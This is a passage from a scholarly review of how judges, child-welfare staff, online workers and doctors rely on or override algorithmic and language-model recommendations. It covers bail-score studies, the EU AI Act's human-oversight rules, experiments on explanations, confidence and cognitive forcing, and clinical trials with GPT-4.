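A prediction differs from a recommendation because the same risk estimate can accompany strict or lenient advice. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the Kentucky law to separate their effects. Judges made bail decisions by phone in a few minutes, and before June 2011 they could already hear each defendant's risk level. The law added advice on what to do without changing how risk was calculated. Judges could refuse the advice by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

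After the law took effect, judges decided not to require money bail about 50% more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of the increase came from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to hear them. After accounting for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase to the recommendation itself in cases near the cut-off. Only 32% of all defendants had avoided money bail before the law, so even after the increase, judges still required it in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it. Releases rose less than decisions not to require money bail, presumably because many defendants who face money bail pay it and are released.

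If a recommendation only conveyed a prediction, it should have changed little for judges who already had the prediction. Albright's explanation is that it changed who would take the blame. In a simplified form of the model, a judge requires money when

*P*(misconduct) × blame for misconduct > *P*(detention) × cost of detaining someone

where the first probability applies if the judge is lenient and the second if the judge requires money. Suppose they are 0.2 and 0.5, the cost of detention is 1 and the blame for misconduct is 4. The left side is 0.8 and the right side 0.5, so the judge requires money. If the judge can say that the law recommended leniency, the blame might fall to 2. The left side is then 0.4 and the judge lets the person go, with the same view of the risk as before.

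The data fit this account but don't show judges' motives, and some judges may have been respecting the legislature's wishes. There is also slight evidence for it from Virginia, where the risk tool for sex offenders authorised longer sentences for high scores but not shorter ones for low scores, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient. A designer who turns a score into advice may therefore change decisions without improving anyone's knowledge, and should justify the cut-off as a policy choice. In Kentucky, for example, the cut-off put 90% of defendants in the group recommended for leniency.

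### The outcomes nobody sees

To find out whether an override was right, a researcher needs to know what would have happened if the recommendation had been followed. Suppose a score recommends releasing 100 people, and a judge releases 80 of them, of whom eight commit misconduct. The judge jails the other 20, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. If none of them would have committed misconduct, following the score would have produced a misconduct rate of 8%, better than the judge's 10%. If all of them would have, the rate would have been 28%. A researcher can't tell from the court records whether the judge jailed 20 harmless people or the 20 most dangerous.

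Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, faced this problem in a study of 62 bail judges and almost 38,000 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. Under the most extreme assumptions about the people in jail, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could have done worse than the algorithm.

They narrowed the range by comparing judges, since cases reached judges almost at random within each shift. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. Their defendants resemble those of stricter judges, so the behavior of the people they release shows roughly how the people stricter judges jailed would have behaved. The researchers extended the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen under a judge who released everyone below that score. This method can fail if the pattern doesn't continue to that extreme, but it is much better than counting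 only the people who went free. Kleinberg and colleagues also relied partly on differences between judges.

Angelova and colleagues then calculated, for each judge,

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Keeping the release rate the same means that a judge who is merely more lenient than the algorithm's designers does not look less skilled.

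### What the better judges knew

The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random choices.

The explanation for Virginia, that judges have other goals, is less convincing here. This city's bail law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers analyzed defendants separately by age, race and charge. Some judges may still pursue aims the law doesn't allow, but most judges appear to rely too little on the risk scores.

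The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. The difference seems to come from private information, meaning facts available to the judge but not to the algorithm. The report on each defendant included such facts; one described a homeless defendant with signs of mental illness who was already on release for similar charges. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the others put far more on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After another defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail low-risk people, although they could learn almost nothing from that arrest about the person in front of them.

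A court can't easily let only the good judges override the score, because they make up about six of the 62 judges (10 per cent) and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them. The good judges had no more experience than the others, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. Asking judges for better reasons when they override may be more practical. "Has a place in a treatment programme from Monday" is a fact that the model lacks, while "flight risk" only restates what the score already estimates. Courts could record such facts and later check which of them predicted outcomes, at least for the people they released.

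### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the program predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to be removed from home, it marks the report for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the report.

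For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so staff saw wrong scores. Most were close to correct, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what staff had done.

| Reports | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| All those marked for mandatory investigation | 66% |
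| Those wrongly marked for mandatory investigation | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Staff were better at correcting for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. They investigated reports with scores that were too low about twice as often as other reports with the same displayed score. When they did, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families, compared with 15% for the other reports. Most wrongly marked reports still led to an investigation. Below the highest scores, staff showed no clear sign of correcting scores that were too high.

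Staff took the program into account. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory mark, up from 58%, while the overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45%. But they also heard the caller and could open the family's records, which still correctly showed the history missing from the model's inputs. They had learned to read those records before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who started later would do as well. Bainbridge raised the same worry about how the second generation of plant operators would develop their skills.

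The results don't show that staff recognised wrong scores. Staff who read the records carefully and gave the score moderate weight would have produced the same pattern without suspecting a fault. Working this way is still a useful safeguard, but only while staff have a separate source of evidence and time to use it. A hotline that replaced the records with the score to save time would lose that safeguard.

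Missing outcomes limit this study too. Nobody knows what an investigator would have found in the homes that staff did not refer for investigation, and opening a case is another official's decision, which doesn't prove that a child was in danger. The researchers also measured errors against the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction, and some of the records used to calculate it had changed since the call.

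### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In several of their experiments, people used admissions data to predict how well business students would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions and the results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a person's. Those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

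Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, and could change it after receiving advice. They moved further towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

The two results are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model's errors were also generally willing to rely on it. Appreciation for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was people's own estimate rather than another person's. It also weakened among professional forecasters, which made them less accurate.

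Judges meet all three conditions for aversion, since they are experienced, the alternative to the score is their own judgement, and they hear about its failures, which are many because crime is hard to predict. In Virginia, even a model that Stevenson and Doleac built themselves explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this difficulty is why researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a right answer, and aversion in forecasting, where every method often fails.

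But visible failures can't fully explain judges' aversion to the recommendations. Judges see the misconduct of people who were released, but never see when someone in jail would have behaved well if released. If visible failures caused the aversion, judges should lose faith mainly in recommendations to release. But judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected recommendations to detain far more often, perhaps because the law there favours release.

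A designer could tell users in advance how often a good forecast will be wrong, and show the program's record beside that of unaided decisions. This may not help much, because participants in the 2015 experiments had seen such a comparison and many still preferred the person. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite later work in which people accepted an algorithm more readily if they could adjust its output, at some loss of accuracy.

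### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Officials might also accept advice about some groups and reject it about others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) use the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily because it matches a stereotype. They tested this in the Netherlands with imaginary decisions about teachers' contracts, varying whether an unfavourable prediction concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority. In a study of 904 people, participants followed the prediction more often when it fitted the stereotype, whether they were told it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The effect did not appear in a further study of 1,345 civil servants.

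Civil servants may have been unusually careful in the study that produced the second result, because the researchers ran it soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. None of the studies found that people followed an algorithm more than a human expert. With one positive result and one negative, the effect remains uncertain.

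Court records show similar patterns, which may have more than one cause. In the Virginia courts that responded most to the scores, racial gaps in sentencing grew, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. In Kentucky, Albright (2024), an earlier version of the bail study, found that the recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. But about three-quarters of that difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for how much each judge responded to the recommendation, because judges with more Black defendants had followed it less regardless of the defendant's race.

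A state can therefore create a racial gap even if it gives identical advice about people with identical scores and each judge treats both groups alike. Testing the score for bias would not reveal this, so an agency has to compare overrides between groups and between offices. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff followed the program's strictest advice more readily for Black children than for white children.

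### A human reviewer required by law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including some used in recruitment, education and public services. Under Article 14, a supplier must deliver such a system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, notice malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output (automation bias).

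These duties do not apply yet. The European Union delayed them in an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Besides requiring human review, the Act bans some practices. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, includes predicting whether an individual will commit a crime among them, although the legal text bans this only where the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality.

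Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person overseeing the algorithm. Green proposes that an agency first show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports its plan for human oversight. The public would then review the proposal before the agency could go ahead.

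The earlier experiments support Green's first point, especially as an objection to a duty of awareness. Skitka's students knew their aid could be wrong, yet most still followed some of its wrong advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that awareness is hard to enforce. It also points out that the duty falls mainly on suppliers, although automation bias also depends on design and on the setting where people use the system. The clause on automation bias names only over-reliance, but a reviewer who constantly warns herself against trusting the machine could become more like the 90% of bail judges whose overrides made things worse.

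The Allegheny results are the best reply to Green, because staff there limited the harm from a real fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as an argument against full automation. But their study describes one office with trained staff, good records and a program that had not yet replaced the staff or the records, so it shows that oversight can work under those conditions. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to prove that it meets them.

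Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are unreliable and looks for ways to organise oversight around that fact. He argues that people whose decision is a necessary part of the process, like a judge setting bail, need different safeguards from people who step in to correct a system's decision. Apart from accuracy, a reviewer may also be worth having because a defendant can tell a judge about a new job or a sick child, and because somebody has to answer for the decision. That defence depends on the reviewer listening, but in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

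## Experiments on how a recommendation is shown

A law can put a person in charge of a program's output, but the supplier decides what that person sees. The screen may show only the answer, add a reason or a confidence figure, or withhold the answer until the user has given their own. Researchers have mostly compared these designs by giving online workers simple tasks, because this lets the researchers know the right answers and control how often the program is wrong.

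### Explanations

Explanations might help users reject wrong recommendations by revealing bad reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) noted that in eight early studies that seemed to show explanations improve decisions, the AI would have done better alone than with its users. When an AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them accept its answers more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

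Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions like those in the US law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and some of these also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that the researchers had prepared. Each group had about 100 people. Workers judging reviews earned a bonus if they scored above 90%, so copying the AI, which scored 84%, would not earn it.

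The explanations did not improve accuracy. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence figure, and 88% with an explanation added. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, people who saw explanations did better when the AI was wrong. Most of its errors there were obvious to people, who learned the right answer after each review and may have become wary of the AI.

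The researchers also tried explanations that argued for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases but were no more accurate overall, presumably because they rejected some right answers as well as wrong ones. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw explanations written by an expert still called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the answer and confidence figure. A supplier that chose between designs by surveying users could easily pick one that doesn't improve accuracy.

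Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the data, combining all the groups that saw the AI's answers.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 81.5% | 87.7% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People with AI | 88.9% | 91.2% | 69.3% |
| Effect of AI on people when it was right | +11.3 points | +6.3 points | +24.7 points |
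| Effect of AI on people when it was wrong | −13.2 points | −10.9 points | −14.2 points |

People did worse with the AI's help than without it on all 23 reviews and questions that the AI got wrong. The overall benefit therefore depended on the AI being right most of the time. If it had been right on only half the beer reviews, with the same gains and losses, people would have done slightly worse than with no AI. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the advantage over the AI on the logic questions might disappear with a different set of questions, since there were only 20.

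*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations written by language models. In an experiment with about 6,400 decisions, people saw a prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Neutral and mildly persuasive explanations led people to follow the prediction more often, but no kind of explanation changed their accuracy. The extremely persuasive explanations had little effect on how often people followed it, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

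### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, replied that earlier explanations had failed because they saved people no work. Reading an argument for an answer to a logic question takes about as much effort as answering the question. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. In a simple version, if the AI is wrong with probability *q*, avoiding an error is worth *V* and checking costs effort worth *K*, then checking pays when

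*qV* > *K*

An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes *K* much smaller. To test this, the researchers had people find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants in the first study also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

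The highlighted route made no difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where tracing a route was much easier than finding one, and people also became more accurate. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes too, but did not find one.

Further studies varied how hard the AI's route was to check and how much people were paid. People over-relied on the AI more when it listed directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to follow step by step, than when it highlighted the route. The list did not reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong suggestions, although only 15 people saw this version. In another study, people over-relied less when they were paid 50 cents for each maze solved than when they were paid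 1 cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a reliable check is worth 10 cents at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. Beck and colleagues had found no effect from a bonus in their study of emissions figures, but they offered it only to the most accurate tenth of workers, so the reward for checking any one figure was small and uncertain.

These results support the cost-benefit account, but mazes are an unusually favorable test of it. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is correct, whereas highlighted words in a review do not prove that the writer liked the beer. The researchers also gave every wrong answer a visibly flawed explanation, but a real program may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Users must also be able to interpret the evidence, and many of Beck and colleagues' workers could not. A designer should therefore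 time how long users take to check an answer using the explanation and how long they take to work it out themselves. If the two times are similar, the explanation will probably not help them catch errors.

### Making people think first

Designers can make it harder for people to accept advice without examining it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this, which they called cognitive forcing functions. In one, users made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their decision. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

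The 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some people worked without AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient to remove. It averages the results for the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly.

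| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions that people followed | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forced thought reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy didn't rise either. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% with forced thought. Because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, this small loss cancelled out most of the gain on wrong ones. The design makes most sense where following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

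Buçinca and colleagues stress that the forcing designs made the experience worse for users. Users rated these designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. Their ratings of trust and of willingness to use the system were also slightly lower, but not significantly so, and they did not find the task more difficult. The differences between individuals are a clearer warning, because users who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong.

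The researchers also tested whether people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited more. When the AI was wrong, forcing these people to think raised their share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%. For the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy hard thinking and from 9% to 26% for the others, so the advantage appeared only in fully correct answers.

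Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea with generative AI. They had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the draft it produced. Some first had to identify the plan's assumptions, others had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed, and others did both. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort, and asking both questions did not work better. Users thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, although it was less effective.

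Forcing users to think has continued to reduce over-reliance with newer AI, but the effect depends on what users have to do. The "Verify" label in Skitka's cockpit simulation may have failed because users could ignore it, whereas these designs required them to act before continuing. The Swedish screening trial similarly had radiologists search an image before turning on the program's marks.

### Confidence as a number

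A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the program is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it marks as 90% certain are correct. Suppose a program gives 60 answers at 90% and 40 at 60%. If these figures are calibrated, it gets 54 of the first group and 24 of the second right, or 78 in all. A doctor who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of case should follow the program on the first 60 and use her own judgement on the other 40. She can then expect to get 54 + 30 = 84 right, more than she or the program would alone. If the program displayed 78% on every case, the figure would still be calibrated, but she couldn't use it to tell which cases to decide herself.

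Neural networks often give badly calibrated confidence figures. Bansal and colleagues corrected theirs by comparing the AI's confidence with its results on a separate set of reviews. The corrected figures were informative, because the AI was wrong on only one of the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident and on seven of the other 25. Someone who followed the AI on the high-confidence 25 and judged the rest with the 82% accuracy of people working alone would score about 89%, the same as the group that saw the AI's answers and confidence figures. But the experiment can't show that the figures caused this group's score, because no group saw the answers without them.

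Even a calibrated figure can mislead a user who disagrees with the program. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, the program is right 80% of the time and the user 75% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The program is right and the user wrong in 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%. When they disagree, which is when the user needs the figure, the program is right in only 20 of 35 cases, or 57%, although the screen shows 80%.

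*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a quiz tournament. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, worked with 16 AI programs built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one type of question, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI programs' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When the team and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was little better than chance at showing who was right. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one program answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

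Different developers had built the programs, so 90% confidence from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. A designer who shows several programs side by side should first calibrate them on the same questions and check the figures separately on cases where users tend to disagree. The players seem to have recognised this problem, because they cited confidence as the reason for only about 2% of their decisions. They relied far more on whether the two programs agreed. This usually worked, but when one program repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to an available right answer 64.5% of the time.

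### Confidence in words

A chat assistant can also express confidence through phrases such as "I'm sure" or "I think". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes tests by Xiong and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4 expressed too much confidence, and no single method of prompting corrected this across models and subjects. Other work in the survey suggests that models imitate how people express certainty in the training text, so "I'm sure" may be a poor guide to how likely an answer is to be right.

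Users still respond to such phrases. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports an experiment in which bilingual participants saw answers to difficult trivia questions in English and another language, with wording that expressed different degrees of certainty. It combines two rates:

over-reliance risk = rate of reliance on confident wording × rate of overconfidence

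Several of its estimates for GPT-4o fall between 7% and 12%. The researchers chose difficult questions so that participants would depend on the model, so the risk would probably be lower among people who know the subject. The formula still shows that a supplier can reduce the risk by making the model express less certainty when it is likely to be wrong, even if users keep believing what it says.

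An answer can also seem confident without any such phrase. LACIE, a method for improving how models express confidence, treats details, background and claims of expertise as implicit signs of certainty. If users read them that way, a long, detailed answer will seem more reliable than a short one with the same chance of being right. Gor and colleagues found some support for this when they compared 57 features of the explanations in their tournament. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question, but coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were better signs that the answer was right. The use of evidence from the question was the only feature that ranked high both as a predictor of players' choices and as a sign of a right answer. Programs that quoted more may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't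 show why players chose the explanations they did.

Users notice some faults. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which people were less confident in their own answers when a language model's explanation was inconsistent, but no more or less accurate. They answered correctly 67% of the time when the model was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong, although some of that gap may be because the questions the model got wrong were harder.

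### Better than either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to estimate how well people and AI usually work together, which a single experiment can't show. To compare different tasks, it measured each difference as *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

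The combination usually beat both people and the AI when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI scored 73% both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still less than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites research that attributes the gains less to overall accuracy than to people and AI having different information and making different kinds of errors.

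The result also depended on the type of task. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but slightly better when creating something, such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts, whereas in most decision experiments both do the whole task and the person then picks an answer. Showing explanations or confidence made no significant difference.

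Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. They covered 420 papers, almost all of them new. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual ones. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The new analysis does not report the earlier finding that creative tasks did better on the second comparison, so that finding still needs confirmation.

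In these studies, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The AI was often better than its users, so explanations could have produced these gains just by persuading people to accept more of its answers. The result therefore does not contradict the findings of Bansal and colleagues. The studies also differed in many other ways.

Conversation with a model may help people more than fixed advice does. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with one of two language models. People alone scored 55.5%. GPT-4o scored 71% alone, and working with it raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points. A small Llama model scored 39% alone, and working with it raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 points. People improved even on questions the model could not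 solve alone, which never happened with the fixed advice in Bansal and colleagues' data.

These people were also fairly good at telling whose answer was right. In one part of the data, they answered before consulting the model. When their answer differed from the model's, the share of their own right answers they kept and the share of the model's right answers they adopted added up to 1.47. Someone who ignored the evidence would score 1. The averages Berger and colleagues reported for fixed advice add up to 1.14. The comparison is rough, partly because a model may give a better answer in conversation than it gave when tested alone.

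The quiz teams also did well, with 43% of their own first answers right and 82% of their final answers. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have scored 78%. The teams abandoned a right answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. But the teams were experts who could discuss each answer, and the question writers had deliberately mixed material that is hard for people with material that is hard for AI. On another type of question, the teams had to decide in advance whether to let an AI answer for them. Most gained points by switching off a weak AI, but 73% of these decisions came later than would have been best.

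Beating both partners is a demanding standard and not always the right one. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a comparison with people alone is more useful where law or ethics rules out leaving the decision to the AI. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) adds several objections. Researchers can apply the standard only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the program about the patient in front of her. A person and a program that both perform poorly can meet it by doing slightly better together, and a good average can hide worse results for one group of patients.

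The standard also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time and effort it takes, which Ferrario and colleagues want researchers to weigh against each other. For example, if a clinic made its doctors wait 30 seconds for each patient's recommendation, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, they would spend half an hour waiting for every 60 patients.

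## Chat assistants used by doctors and programmers

In most experiments on explanations and confidence figures, the researchers chose the question and the program picked an answer from a short list. A doctor using a chat assistant has to decide what to ask and which facts about the patient to type in. The reply may be several paragraphs of reasoning in which a wrong step reads as smoothly as a right one. Sánchez points out that a radiologist can easily check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

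Chat assistants can also do a whole task for someone who is still learning how to do it. A programmer can get working code without understanding it, so using an assistant may affect her future skills as well as her current work.

### Doctors with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the whole answer.

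The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The margin of error for the difference ran from four points worse with GPT-4 to eight points better, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Using GPT-4 did not clearly save time either. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The model therefore helped the doctors little, even though it did much better than they did. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, while the doctors had no training, and 14 of the 50 had used such a model at most once before. The scoring also rewarded completeness, so part of the model's lead may reflect longer lists of findings rather than better diagnoses. Its score of 92% comes from only three runs through six cases, and doctors had already selected and summarised the facts, which is a large part of the work in a clinic.

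GPT-4 is now an old model, and later ones diagnose better. The medical reference service epocrates summarises a 2026 study in *Science* that tested a later model on 76 emergency cases. At the first assessment, when doctors know least about a patient, the model was right or nearly right in 67.1% of cases and doctors in 50.0% to 55.3%. According to Narang, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, the model was OpenAI's o1-preview, which newer models have also overtaken. But the study compared the model with doctors, and doctors who use a better model still have to work out what to ask it and when to believe its answers.

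### A better way of using the model

*From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial designed in response to Goh and colleagues' result. The clinician and a customised GPT-4 each assessed the case independently, and the program then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians scored 85% when the program's assessment came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% with conventional references. Clinicians who used the program did about as well as the program alone.

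Both trials used GPT-4, so the procedure probably explains much of the improvement, although they may have differed in other ways. Clinicians no longer had to think of the right question, and they could see at once which points were in dispute.

An assistant can also work without the doctor asking it anything. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant. The gain over ordinary practice may be smaller, because the unassisted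 doctors could not look anything up. The researchers' affiliations include the assistant's maker.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it did so 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled them. Only the 17-point difference could be due to seeing the suggestion, and even that could be chance. A study that counted all agreement with wrong advice as over-reliance would have overstated the effect about threefold.

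The benefit also depends on what the doctor already knows. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased answers from the model removed much of the gain.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors' notes looked different after a chatbot had assessed the patient. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale. However, this kind of test would not detect a few wrong diagnoses that doctors had taken from the chatbot.

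### Wrong advice for doctors trained in AI

Training might teach doctors to catch a model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. Each doctor had six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

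Doctors given some flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, and those given only sound ones scored 84.9%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the second. Both groups had sound recommendations on three of the cases. If they did equally well on those, the gaps on the cases where the recommendations differed were about twice as large, at 23 and 29 percentage points.

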